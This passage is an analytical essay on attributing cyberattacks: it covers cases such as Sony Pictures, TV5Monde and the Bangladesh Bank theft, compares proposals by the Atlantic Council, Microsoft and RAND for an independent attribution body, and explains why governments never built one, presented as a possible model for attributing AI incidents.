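# Independent cyber attribution bodies as models for attributing AI incidents

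## What it means to attribute a cyberattack, and why findings are doubted

In cybersecurity, attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack, and public attribution means openly naming the person, group or state responsible. Both are hard. Attackers route their traffic through other people's computers, use each other's tools and sometimes plant clues that implicate someone else. Accused states also tend to deny responsibility.

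Between 2014 and 2017, the Atlantic Council (a Washington think tank), Microsoft and the RAND Corporation (a nonprofit American research organisation) each proposed a permanent international body to attribute cyberattacks. RAND made its proposal in *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a study that Microsoft paid for. About half of the study covers what goes wrong when people attribute attacks now. Harm that people do with AI systems, or that AI systems do by themselves, raises the same question of who is responsible, so the cyber proposals are an obvious place to look for a model.

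### Machine, person and responsible party

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) distinguishes three meanings of attribution: identifying the machines an attack came from, the person or organisation that set it in motion, and the party ultimately responsible for it. Lin illustrates these with an invented case. Someone breaks into a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco through a computer in Arkansas belonging to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, is controlling Karen's machine from a computer in Greece. The head of the group, Sergey, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior member of Russia's security service, the FSB. The two did not discuss computers over a recent dinner, but Ivan told Sergey that some activity at a Defense Department site in San Francisco was giving him trouble.

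Investigators start with Karen because the San Francisco machine recorded her internet address. Her service provider may be able to match the address to her name, if it still has the records and she was not sharing the address with other customers. If it can, and her computer holds malware that keeps contacting an address in Greece, investigators can get to George's computer. They still can't conclude that George was using it, since somebody else could have stolen his login. Lin compares this to a pedestrian being killed by John Doe's car, which someone else may have been driving. To show that George carried out the attack, investigators need evidence from outside the machines, such as a question he posted on a private Chinese forum, eight days before the attack, about security at the San Francisco site.

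If George carried out the attack, Lin thinks one could make a plausible case for holding Greece (where he sat), China (whose citizen he is), the crime group, or Russia responsible. More forensic data will not settle which, because the answer depends on what a state has to answer for. Lin borrows a scale from the researcher Jason Healey. It runs from states that cannot detect hacking on their territory, to states that forbid it but cannot stop it, to states that tolerate, encourage or direct it, and finally to states whose own military or intelligence services do the hacking. Governments have not agreed where on that scale blame begins. Identifying the responsible party is therefore partly a legal and political question, while identifying the machine and the person is a factual one, however difficult.

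Investigators can also skip a step, linking machines to a responsible party without identifying the people who used them. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant reported on a group it called APT1 ("advanced persistent threat" is the industry's term for a skilled intruder who stays inside a network for a long time). Mandiant identified machines the group used and linked the group, with high confidence, to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, but it could not establish the hackers' real names with any certainty.

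### The evidence and how it misleads

Davis and colleagues sort the evidence into technical traces, political motive and all-source intelligence.

Technical traces are whatever the attacker leaves on the victim's systems and networks, such as malware samples, internet addresses, timestamps that hint at the attacker's working hours, and scraps of text in the code. They are most useful when investigators compare attacks, since attackers reuse their tools. The malware from the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank contained the misspellings "fandation" and "alreay", and finding the same misspellings in another attack would suggest that the same people wrote both programs. But traces are open to interpretation. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, contained the string "myrtus", which some experts read as a biblical allusion pointing to Israel and others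 as "my remote terminal units". Attackers can also fake traces. The Russian-speaking group behind a campaign called Cloud Atlas used a document written on a Spanish speaker's computer and included Arabic text and Hindi characters. A technical fix is unlikely. Davis and colleagues argue that if investigators ever settled on one trace as the equivalent of DNA, capable attackers would concentrate on forging it.

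Political evidence concerns who stood to gain from an attack and who had the specialised knowledge to hit that target. It is a large part of why so many people blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet. It does little to identify the attacker when the motive is common. Many criminal gangs would like to rob a central bank, and North Korea might too.

All-source intelligence combines intercepted communications, human informants and open material. Investigators can learn intent from an intercepted order, but not from a log file. Few governments can collect this material on a large scale, although Davis and colleagues note that a global company may see more than the intelligence service of a weak state. Outsiders cannot check this intelligence. Lin notes that under American intelligence guidelines even a "high confidence" judgment may be wrong, and readers who cannot see the underlying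 material cannot tell how big that risk is.

When hackers attacked TV5Monde, a French-language television network, the technical and political evidence both pointed to the wrong culprit. The attack, on 8 April 2015, knocked out the network's broadcasts for 18 hours. DW's *French TV channel hit by hackers claiming 'IS' ties* reports that the hackers posted threats on its website in French, English and Arabic, and used its Facebook page to publish what they claimed were the identity cards and CVs of French soldiers' relatives. They also replaced its profile pictures with the words "CyberCaliphate" and "Je suIS IS". The jihadist group ISIS had a clear motive for such an attack, and most people believed the claim.

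The 2015 cyberattack on the French broadcaster TV5Monde was a false flag, meaning the attackers planted evidence to make it look like someone else's work. By June, French investigators were focusing on APT28, a Russian hacking group, a judicial source told the newspaper L'Express (DW, *Russian hackers suspected in French TV cyberattack*, 2015). The security firm FireEye also linked the attack to APT28, based on the malware, the timestamps and the hackers' servers.

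That identified a group, but the French government did not name a state until 29 April 2025. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) stated that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had used APT28 to sabotage TV5Monde. France had never made such an accusation before, according to the Washington Examiner's *France accuses Russia of cyberattacks and election interference*. It took two months to get from the wrong group to the probable right one, and ten years to get an official answer about who was behind it. The ministry's statement contained no evidence about the TV5Monde case.

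### Persuading other people

Davis and colleagues treat reaching a finding and getting others to believe it as separate problems. The attack on the film studio Sony Pictures is the best-known case in which an investigator was sure of a finding but could not convince doubters.

In November 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace disabled thousands of Sony Pictures' computers and leaked the studio's emails and unreleased films. They also threatened cinemas over *The Interview*, a comedy about the assassination of North Korea's leader. On 19 December, the FBI blamed the North Korean government and gave three reasons in a press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*. First, the data-deleting malware resembled malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had written. Second, internet addresses associated with North Korea had communicated with addresses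 written into the malware. Third, the tools resembled those used in a 2013 attack on South Korean banks and broadcasters. The FBI withheld its other evidence to protect "sensitive sources and methods".

All three reasons depend on earlier attributions to North Korea, so they gave no grounds for accepting the new one to a reader who doubted the earlier ones or had never seen the evidence for them.

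Many experts doubted that North Korea had attacked Sony. In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) called the evidence circumstantial and easy to fake. He wrote that the attackers could instead have been North Korean citizens acting on their own, pranksters who took up the film only after the press had linked it to the attack, an insider, or a government that took over somebody else's break-in. He allowed that American spies might have recordings of the plot being discussed, but added that he could have written the same about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction in 2003. Schneier also noted who might benefit from blaming North Korea. Allan Friedman, a researcher at George Washington University, told him that overconfidence was a smart diplomatic strategy for the United States because it warned other countries that they would get caught. Sony was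 facing lawsuits, and an attack by a foreign power might give it some protection from them.

Some of the counter-evidence was also weak. In the Los Angeles Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014), Shlomo Argamon of the consulting firm Taia Global described how he and other researchers compared 20 unidiomatic English phrases with word-for-word translations from other languages. Fifteen matched Russian phrases and nine matched Korean ones, so at least four matched both, and the sample was small. Even sceptics told the paper that the FBI might have better evidence it was keeping secret.

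Lin thinks much of the dispute comes from different standards of evidence. Large parts of the public expect evidence that would stand up in court, while governments making national security decisions act on what seems reasonable given everything they know, including what they cannot publish. He quotes the lawyer Jack Goldsmith, who argued that solving attribution "in the basement of Ft. Meade", home of the National Security Agency, does not solve it for the purpose of public justification.

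Later evidence favoured the FBI. In February 2016 a coalition of security firms led by the analytics company Novetta published technical evidence connecting the Sony attack to a hacking team they called the Lazarus Group, but did not name North Korea. In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the Sony attack, the Bangladesh theft and the WannaCry ransomware. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* describes the attacks as linked by connected email and social media accounts, aliases, common code and North Korean internet addresses. A criminal complaint is only an accusation, but this one came much closer to what the doubters had wanted, almost four years after the Sony attack.

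### RAND's diagnosis

The Sony attack was one of 19 cross-border incidents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, dating from a 1986 break-in at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California to WannaCry in 2017. They also consulted practitioners and researchers. They chose the incidents for variety and say the sample is not representative, so it can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

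RAND researchers found no common method for weighing evidence and no shared scale for stating confidence, so a reader cannot tell whether two investigators who both call themselves confident mean the same thing. The way findings became public also varied. The Berkeley hacking case ended in a West German criminal trial, while the public learned about Stuxnet largely through leaks. When hackers took 21.5 million personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, hardly anyone doubted that China was behind it, yet the US government had still made no official accusation when RAND published its study.

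Security firms also lacked a common naming scheme. The group FireEye calls APT28 is Sofacy to Kaspersky and FANCY BEAR to CrowdStrike, and Microsoft called it STRONTIUM. The names do not match exactly, because each firm may define the group by slightly different evidence. In June 2025, Microsoft and CrowdStrike began matching their names to each other, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and CrowdStrike collaborate on shared threat actor mapping system* (2025). Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* stressed, however, that the effort was "not about creating a single naming standard". Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* welcomed a translation table for some 80 groups, but argued that the field still has no public scheme independent of the vendors, whose colourful names double as marketing.

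The biases of those who attribute attacks also cast doubt on their findings. Governments make accusations when it suits them. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 attack on the country's power grid before the energy ministry had set up a commission to investigate. Other governments keep quiet because the public expects them to respond once they name a culprit. Kuehn, Decker and Rauhut observe that official accusations have become more frequent since 2018. Accusations have also become more specific. In July 2026, for example, the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (2026) blamed a single FSB unit for years of espionage. But the public still rarely sees the evidence.

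Security firms have their own reasons to get attributions wrong. Dramatic reports attract clients, so firms feel pressure to publish first, and competitors have a motive to dispute what they publish. Some firms also have national ties that cast doubt on their impartiality. Critics have accused Kaspersky of ignoring suspected Russian attacks, and the CIA's investment fund was an early backer of FireEye, whose chief executive expressed reservations about exposing American operations. Lin argues that company reports also have advantages. They are unclassified, so outsiders can examine them, and victims invite the firms in, so the firms can see damage that government investigators often can't.

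Microsoft's sponsorship is a reason for some caution, because the company had already proposed its own attribution body and sells security products. The finding that governments make poor spokesmen suits a technology company, but it does not depend on Microsoft's word, because the reaction to the FBI's Sony announcement is on the public record.

Davis and colleagues say a credible finding needs strong, clear evidence, preferably evidence that independent experts can examine and vouch for. They say the investigator also needs the necessary skill, a record of accuracy in past cases, a reputation for impartiality, and a transparent method that includes independent review. The FBI had the skill in 2014 but would not open its evidence to review. A new body could publish everything but would not yet have a record of accuracy.

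A published finding doesn't itself punish the attacker, but network defenders can use it to block the attacker's methods, and governments can act on it, as the US Treasury did when it imposed sanctions on Park and his employer the day prosecutors announced the charges. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some attackers do not care about exposure, and that foreign officials indicted in the United States are unlikely ever to be arrested. Kuehn and colleagues see little evidence that naming and shaming changes how the major perpetrators behave.

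## What an independent attribution body would look like: the Atlantic Council, Microsoft and RAND designs

The Atlantic Council, Microsoft and RAND disagreed about whether governments should belong to an attribution body and whether it should do anything after naming a culprit.

### The Atlantic Council's council of states

The earliest design came out of a NATO research workshop in Stockholm in March 2014. *Confidence-Building Measures in Cyberspace*, by Healey, Mallery and colleagues, proposed ways to reduce mistrust and miscalculation between states online. One was a council that would reach a consensus on which state was behind an illegal cyber campaign and then adjudicate between the states involved.

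The fullest description of that council is in *Institutionalizing Transnational Cyber Attribution*, a survey by Grindal, Kuerbis and other academics at the Internet Governance Project, a research group. According to the survey, the council would consider only attacks that reached the legal level of "armed conflict", and enforcement would follow its assessments. The council was modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and on the treaties on biological and nuclear weapons.

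The threshold is very high. Few lawyers would call the attack on Sony or TV5Monde an armed conflict, though Stuxnet arguably was one.

Davis and colleagues classify the council as a mix of state and non-state members. Grindal and colleagues think this confuses helping the council with running it, because companies would supply data and expertise but states would be in charge. The second reading makes more sense for a body that settles disputes between states and expects somebody to enforce the result.

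### Microsoft's two versions

Microsoft became interested in attribution through its campaign for norms, or agreed rules of behaviour such as not attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime. A norm has little effect if nobody can show who broke it. Charney, English and colleagues (2016) also noted in *From Articulation to Implementation* that victims often keep quiet even when they know who attacked them. A government may want to keep watching the intruder or hide how it detected the attack. A company may not want to accuse a state that is one of its customers.

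Microsoft proposed a standing group of technical experts from governments, companies, academia and civil society. The group would analyse attackers' methods and the traces they left, submit its work to peer review, and publish its findings in some cases, under agreed criteria. It would need representatives from at least the five countries with permanent seats on the UN Security Council. It would start with a narrow set of serious attacks, such as theft of trade secrets, attacks on critical infrastructure, and attacks on mass-market technology products, which Microsoft sells.

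Charney and colleagues took the IAEA as their model. They admired its technical expertise and its international board, which usually decides by consensus. They also liked that its safeguards department checks compliance against established criteria but refers enforcement matters to the board.

I don't think the comparison with the IAEA works well, because the IAEA's authority comes from formal agreements between states, and no comparable agreement gives inspectors access to a state's hacking units. An attribution body would have to work mostly from the victim's computers. One advantage, Davis and colleagues point out, is that the victim wants the investigation to succeed, whereas the IAEA often has to police the country it is inspecting. But the attribution body would have much less access to the suspect than the IAEA does. Consensus is also a problem if the members include countries that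 run large hacking operations, since any of them could hold up a finding against itself. States also fund the IAEA, and Grindal and colleagues ask whether they would fund an organisation that exposes their own espionage.

Microsoft dropped governments from the design at some point after 13 April 2017. In June 2016, its *Cybersecurity norms for nation-states and the global ICT industry* described the body as a "public-private forum". On 14 February 2017, in *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), the company's president, Brad Smith, called on governments to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. SecurityWeek quoted him as wanting an independent organisation "that spans the public and private sectors". On 13 April 2017, Smith (2017) still described a "public-private group" of technology companies and governments, and still cited the IAEA as a precedent.

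Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* instead proposes a non-governmental organisation. The paper is undated but presumably came after Smith's April post. A reader commenting on the Internet Governance Project's post about the RAND study said that Microsoft had changed its proposal, and linked to a May 2017 Wired article. If that is right, the change took a few weeks at most.

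In the later version, government experts could help when needed, and governments would decide how to respond to the culprit, but they could not veto a final report. The organisation would sign data-sharing agreements with technology firms, put its findings through peer review and share them internationally. It would investigate only attacks by states or their proxies, mainly those on critical infrastructure such as power and water, essential parts of the world economy such as financial clearing and settlement, or the core systems of the internet. Trade secrets and mass-market products are no longer on the list.

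### RAND's Consortium

RAND called its design the Global Cyber Attribution Consortium. Microsoft sponsored the study and asked RAND to assess the merits of an attribution organisation and explore how to build one. Davis and colleagues excluded states, contrary to Microsoft's published position, although Microsoft's later paper reached much the same conclusion as RAND. The public documents do not show who influenced whom. RAND also listed Microsoft among the organisations that might supply members, along with Kaspersky, Symantec, CrowdStrike, Huawei and several internet standards groups.

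The Consortium would have 20 to 40 members, some of them technical experts from companies and universities and others specialists in law, cyber policy or international affairs. Small teams, often of fewer than ten people, would do the forensic work on each case. The remaining members would supervise the work and "red team" the initial findings by looking for flaws in them.

Davis and colleagues give three reasons for keeping states out:

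- States often base their accusations on intelligence they will not publish, so people go on doubting the findings.
- States accuse each other for political purposes, and as members they would try to shape findings to suit themselves.
- States would try to influence which cases the Consortium took, and steer it away from any that might expose their own operations.

Excluding states is also practical, because the Consortium would not have to wait for the major cyber powers to agree on a treaty, which might take many years or never happen. But it would then have no legal authority and would depend entirely on its reputation, which it would have to build case by case.

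Even if governments are excluded, they could still influence findings through member companies that have ties to them. RAND argues that a sufficiently diverse membership and good procedures should stop any one member from distorting a finding. I find this only partly convincing, because a firm that depends on its government's goodwill would still depend on it however diverse the membership is. But the Consortium would publish disagreements, so readers could at least see whether the members had split along national lines.

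Davis and colleagues at RAND took some encouragement from the investigations into the 2010 sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan and the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Investigators published technical evidence in both cases, and Davis and colleagues judge that the findings became widely accepted despite denials from North Korea and Russia. These precedents are slightly awkward for a body that excludes states, because governments took part in both investigations. Davis and colleagues object to copying them for a different reason, which is that the cooperation ended with each case. Hackers reuse their tools, so investigators need to keep a shared record from one attack to the next.

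| | Atlantic Council, 2014 | Microsoft, June 2016 | Microsoft, later paper | RAND, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | States, with help from companies | Experts from governments, industry, academia and civil society | Mainly forensic experts, in a non-governmental body | 20 to 40 experts, no state representatives |
| Authority | Agreement between states | Expertise and broad representation | Neutrality and transparency | Reputation |
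| Scope | Attacks amounting to "armed conflict" | Severe attacks by states | Major infrastructure attacks by states or their proxies | Major attacks by anyone, if the victim asks |
| Evidence | Includes companies' data | Comes from governments and companies | Comes through agreements with companies | Comes from the victim, plus whatever others volunteer |
| Findings | Consensus finding, then adjudication | Public in some cases | Public, with no government veto | Public, with dissents |
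| Enforcement | Yes | Not part of the expert group's work | None | None, and no recommendations |

### The Bangladesh theft as a test case

RAND lists six core features for the Consortium: rules for opening a case, a process for collecting evidence, a framework for assessing it, standards for stating confidence, procedures for notifying people and publishing, and ratings of an attack's severity and sophistication. The theft from Bangladesh's central bank shows how these features would work, though RAND describes the theft without applying its design to it.

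In February 2016, hackers tried to steal $951 million that Bangladesh's central bank kept in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They sent false withdrawal instructions over SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international transfers. The New York Fed paid out $101 million before it stopped the transfers. Of that, $20 million went to Sri Lanka and was later recovered. The other $81 million went to the Philippines, and most of it was still missing when RAND published its study in 2017.

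**Opening a case.** Only a victim could bring a case, and the Consortium could turn it down. Davis and colleagues compare this to the US Supreme Court, which receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a year and hears about 80. Four of the nine justices can accept a case, and RAND suggests a minority of the Consortium's members could have the same power. Members would weigh the harm done against the money, time and skills available. RAND argues that the minority rule would let in a wider variety of cases. It would also make it harder for a bloc of members to block an embarrassing one.

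The victims-only rule protects victims' privacy, and an investigation without access to the victim's network would probably fail anyway. But the rule also lets a victim who prefers silence prevent the Consortium from investigating. The US government might well have done so after the theft of its personnel records.

It is not obvious who the victim was in the Bangladesh case. The central bank lost the money, the New York Fed acted on the false instructions, and SWIFT's network carried them. RAND would let the Consortium decide who counts as the victim. The central bank is the sensible choice, because the hackers had broken into its systems. It could ask for help even though it is a state institution, because RAND bars states only from membership.

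The Consortium would surely have taken a case as big as this bank robbery, but the Atlantic Council's body would not have, because the robbery was not an armed conflict. It is less clear whether Microsoft's later design would have covered it. That design includes attacks on the financial system only if states or their proxies carry them out, and the obvious suspects in early 2016 were criminals.

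**Collecting evidence.** By asking for an investigation, the bank would signal that it was willing to open its network. The Consortium would specify which data it wanted, how it would get them and how long it would need access. It would also sign confidentiality agreements covering anything unrelated to the break-in. It could then examine log files and malware from the bank's machines.

Other institutions held some of the evidence. The New York Fed had the payment instructions it received, and banks in the Philippines presumably had records of where the money went. RAND's design lets outsiders, including governments, volunteer information, but the Consortium could not force anybody to hand it over.

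The Consortium would publish its method for weighing evidence. RAND suggests that technical evidence might count for more than other kinds, and that easily faked traces should count for less than other technical evidence. Members would analyse the evidence separately, partly so that companies would not have to reveal proprietary methods to competitors. They would then seek a consensus and, if they failed to reach one, issue majority and minority opinions, as the Supreme Court does. Members could also withdraw from a case.

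Security firms examined the Bangladesh malware separately. Symantec and Kaspersky researchers found that it shared code with earlier attacks by the Lazarus Group. One link was a function called "wipe-out", which also appeared in malware from other attacks, including the one on Sony. Kaspersky observed that two other firms, BAE and Anomali, had based the Lazarus connection narrowly on this kind of data-wiping code. In the Consortium, the firms would have debated that evidence before anything was published.

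Separate analysis is a weaker safeguard if the analysts all start from the same earlier work. Symantec and Kaspersky, for example, had both belonged to the Novetta-led coalition that studied Lazarus after the Sony attack. If the coalition had grouped the earlier attacks wrongly, both firms might have repeated the mistake.

**Stating confidence.** RAND's proposed Consortium would say who it thought was responsible and how confident it was, and would separate facts from assumptions and judgments. RAND offers American intelligence standards as an example of how to do this.

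By mid-2016, private investigators had noted that at least three intruders had compromised Bangladesh's central bank, and that one had used malware associated with Lazarus. So the Consortium might have been confident that someone with Lazarus malware was in the network, but less confident that the same intruder sent the transfer instructions.

Novetta's coalition had declined to take the further step of linking Lazarus to North Korea, though other, less formal reports made that link. In March 2017 American intelligence officials suggested that North Korea was involved in the Bangladesh theft but provided no evidence.

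I suspect the Consortium would have named Lazarus and stopped there. RAND's design allows for this, since the Consortium could declare that it needed government intelligence to go further. The 2018 charges against Park Jin Hyok relied partly on email and social media accounts, and prosecutors can compel companies to produce such records, while the Consortium could only request them.

Before publishing, the Consortium would show its main findings to "relevant parties" and give them a fixed period to respond or offer another explanation. RAND does not say whether these parties would include an accused state. They probably should, if the aim is to look fairer than a government accusation.

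The Consortium would then publish every finding, along with technical details that other banks could use to protect themselves. However, when Mandiant released more than 3,000 technical indicators of APT1's activity in 2013, it acknowledged that publication would shorten their useful life and make defenders' jobs harder. It decided that exposing the group was worth these drawbacks.

The Consortium would not recommend punishment or even refer a case to the International Court of Justice or the UN Security Council, because a referral could look like a call for prosecution. Bangladesh could still use the finding however it liked.

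RAND proposes a common scale for the severity of cyberattacks, which might consider physical damage, financial loss or threats to a country's political independence. For the Bangladesh Bank theft, someone would have to decide whether to count the $81 million stolen or the $951 million the hackers tried to steal.

The attribution body would rate the attackers' sophistication separately, because victims have an incentive to exaggerate it. The hackers who broke into Bangladesh Bank in 2016 came close to stealing nearly a billion dollars, even though they misspelled "foundation" in a transfer request.

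### Missing intelligence and missing money

Davis and colleagues call the lack of access to government intelligence a "key weakness" of their design. They accept that some cases will be impossible without it, but argue that private investigators have managed without it in important cases, and cite APT1, Sony and the 2016 hack of the US Democratic National Committee. Sony is a poor example if the goal is to name a state, since the private coalition named only Lazarus. RAND also gives no estimate of how many cases the Consortium could solve by itself.

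The study discusses funding only briefly and says the Consortium must settle it before launch. International organisations usually charge their member states, but the Consortium cannot do this. Charging member companies is awkward because some are far richer than others, and the Consortium could look as if its wealthiest members owned it.

RAND offers two alternatives to state funding. A philanthropic foundation could pay at first, and the Consortium could later seek money from a body such as the UN, but this later money would bring states back as funders. RAND's other option is for large technology and telecommunications companies, such as Microsoft, to pool the money.

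RAND gives no budget, but a student team at the University of Washington estimated the cost of a similar company-run body the same year. *Cyberattack Attribution* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2017) puts it at $40 million for the first year and $30 million a year after that, which member companies would be required to pay.

In the students' design, an executive council of company representatives would have to approve each finding by supermajority before publication. This would give the companies a good deal of control over accusations that could lose them business. Microsoft had warned in its 2016 paper that the attacking state might be a customer.

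## Why no such body was created

None of the bodies that the Atlantic Council, Microsoft and RAND proposed exists today. *An International Attribution Mechanism for Hostile Cyber Operations* (Shany and Schmitt, 2020) found that three years after the RAND study, there was still no concrete effort to build one. Governments have since created a permanent UN forum on cybersecurity, but its job is to host discussions, not to investigate attacks.

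### What people set up instead

In 2019 Microsoft joined Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation in establishing a related body, the CyberPeace Institute, which planned to carry out and coordinate investigations of sophisticated attacks. But Shany and Schmitt describe it as "less an attribution mechanism" than a producer of information that helps others attribute attacks. Schmitt sat on the institute's advisory board, so he had no obvious reason to play down its role.

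A group of academics came closer to RAND's idea. In December 2018 ICT4Peace, a Swiss advocacy organisation, proposed an independent network whose members would review each other's attributions. With Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech and several other organisations, ICT4Peace began forming what it called the "nucleus of an informal network" of universities and civil society groups. They met first in Toronto. In August 2019 the German foreign ministry sponsored a larger meeting in Zurich, which about two dozen people attended, including officials from a few European governments, one Chinese participant and one Russian.

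The academics and companies in Zurich sketched a plan, which the Internet Governance Project later described. Members would choose an incident, spend up to 12 months establishing the facts, and review each other's work, all without government involvement. The network would not name a culprit. Each member would decide for itself whether to accuse anyone, which would avoid making governments uncomfortable. The Internet Governance Project supported the plan but thought leaving accusations to individual members was "too clever by half", because companies and governments could still pick whichever facts suited them. It wanted the network to issue consensus statements, as RAND's Consortium would have done.

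The participants had still not agreed on what form the body should take by May 2020, when more than two dozen researchers and practitioners met online. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Workshop synopsis building transnational attribution day 1* (2020), Serge Droz of ICT4Peace said that no single organisation could lead the work, while Hans Klein of Georgia Tech argued for a global entity. The workshop appears to be the network's last documented activity, and the network seems never to have published a joint attribution.

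Meanwhile, governments continued to discuss cybersecurity at the UN. Until 2021 they held two parallel sets of talks, one for a limited number of states and one for all, each with a two-year mandate. UNIDIR's *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT 7 Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026) explains that running both stretched small states' resources, and that many states came to want a single process. In July 2025 states agreed on a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, open to all 193 UN members. *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, published by interface, gives 30 and 31 March 2026 as the dates of the forum's opening session.

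The Global Mechanism has two working groups, one on specific threats to international security and one on helping countries build their defences. Neither subject includes identifying who carried out a particular attack. Global Partners Digital (2026) reports that the forum makes all its decisions by consensus, so any state that expected to be accused could block a proposal to add an investigative arm.

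### Governments wanted to decide for themselves

The council of states proposed by the Atlantic Council and the expert group proposed by Microsoft in 2016 both needed governments to take part, but the most powerful governments were reluctant to. At Lucca in April 2017, the G7 foreign ministers declared that each state is free to determine for itself, in accordance with international law, which state was behind a cyberattack. NATO leaders called attribution "a sovereign national prerogative" in 2018. When the EU set up its cyber sanctions in 2019, it described attribution as "a sovereign political decision taken on a case-by-case basis".

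Shany and Schmitt held workshops with officials, diplomats, lawyers and industry executives, and found two explanations. The simpler one is that strong cyber powers thought an international body would be redundant. They have their own forensic teams and spies, can ask allies for help, and can retaliate or impose sanctions once they know who attacked them.

The other explanation is that some states prefer to keep the law on cyber operations vague because it leaves them more freedom to act, and an attribution body would help clarify which operations are illegal. These states believe that clear rules would restrain law-abiding states and do little to restrain their adversaries.

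Shany and Schmitt call their reasons tentative. The workshops ran under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants to reveal who said what, so nobody can check which governments held these views. But the public G7, NATO and EU texts are consistent with these views.

According to the Internet Governance Project, one European government represented in Zurich was interested in setting up an attribution organisation itself, as a "tool for diplomatic pressure". Another said that governments would not accept a body's findings unless they had first agreed a treaty on attribution. The Project doubted that such a treaty would ever come, and thought it would take a long time if it did. It had also heard elsewhere that some governments did not want to give up attribution because they considered it political.

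The Internet Governance Project replied that publishing an attribution may be political, but that who carried out an attack is a matter of fact. This is right about which machine was used and who operated it, but less convincing about which state was responsible, because that is partly a legal and political question.

Governments have also resisted rules about evidence. In 2015 a UN expert group that included all five permanent members of the Security Council agreed that accusations against states "should be substantiated", but only as a voluntary norm. The United States and Britain say that they have no legal duty to publish evidence when they accuse another state. Kristen Eichensehr, an American law professor, has called the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands "shortsighted" for trying to stop customary law from developing on the subject. (Customary law grows out of what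 states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.) The Chinese legal scholar Fan Yang quotes her criticism in *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* by Levite, Lu and colleagues (2022).

Governments' resistance is weaker evidence against an attribution body than it looks. A government that refuses to publish its intelligence could still show some of it to investigators in confidence. The Dutch foreign ministry even helped pay for Shany and Schmitt's research into whether an international mechanism was feasible.

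States have accepted international attribution of chemical attacks. In June 2018 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) authorised its director-general to help identify those behind a chemical attack if the country where it happened asks. Britain campaigned for this, though a month earlier its attorney general had set out the British view that the law does not oblige a state to disclose its evidence about a cyberattack. It probably matters that a treaty bans chemical weapons outright and that the OPCW already had inspectors and laboratories, whereas most major powers spy on each other's networks and intend to continue.

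State reluctance is enough to explain why the Atlantic Council's design was never adopted. Participants in Shany and Schmitt's workshops also thought the design lacked detail and was too ambitious about what should follow a finding. Microsoft's 2016 version met further resistance because states were wary of sharing decisions about state responsibility with companies, and some people distrusted Microsoft's motives. A Russian think tank's proposal for an international cyber court, which Grindal and colleagues include in their survey, would also have needed the consent of these reluctant governments.

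### What Chinese scholars want

China is accused far more often than it accuses others, and Chinese scholars have written a good deal about the problems with public attribution. The study by Levite and colleagues was a joint project of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. In it, Fan Yang argues that poorly supported accusations do not deter anyone, because they require so little of the accuser, and that they breed resentment in a country that is constantly accused.

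Yang proposes that a state should have to consult the suspect confidentially, within a time limit, before accusing it publicly. A public accusation should normally include "clear and convincing" evidence that others can cross-check, and the state may have to answer for a false one. Eichensehr also wants accusers to publish enough evidence for others to check their claims, so on this point she is closer to Yang than to her own government.

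Lu Chuanying, of the Shanghai Institutes, goes further and recommends a UN regime for public attribution modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Microsoft chose the same model in 2016. But Lu considers accusations by companies and the media even less reliable than those by governments, and suspects security firms of exaggerating threats to win business, so a consortium of mostly Western companies would be unlikely to satisfy him.

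The study's seven joint recommendations did not include Lu's proposal. Instead, the American and Chinese participants suggested that the accuser take its complaint privately to the suspected state, which would investigate and report back. If nothing useful happened within an agreed period, the accuser could go public. The participants noted that a formal international mechanism would be hard to create when states will not reveal their intelligence sources. They also noted that Americans would probably answer the demand for more evidence by saying that the Chinese government controls its own networks well enough to know whether the accusations are true.

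A second joint study, *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), brought together Chinese and European lawyers. They found that none of the states that have published their legal positions says the law requires them to disclose evidence, although Russia has said states should not accuse others without supplying technical evidence. The Chinese team warned that secret evidence increases the risk of mistaken accusations and unjustified retaliation.

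The two teams also disagreed about evidence that investigators obtain illegally, for example by secretly searching computers in another country. The Chinese team thinks a state should not base a public accusation on such evidence. The European team thinks a state may rely on it if the accusation is correct, but must answer separately for how it got the evidence. An attribution body that adopted the Chinese rule would find it harder to name states, because some of the most useful evidence is on computers in the suspect's territory.

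The 2025 study covers legal rules and evidence, and a neutral body is not among its listed subjects. So the support for such a body comes from Lu, who wants it inside the UN. Lu and Yang wrote as scholars, and their chapters do not commit the Chinese government to anything.

### Why companies and academics did not build one

RAND's Consortium had no state members and Microsoft's later design gave governments no veto, so government reluctance cannot have blocked either directly. Nobody involved seems to have explained publicly why these bodies never started, so the reasons have to be inferred from what observers said about the designs and from how companies and victims behave.

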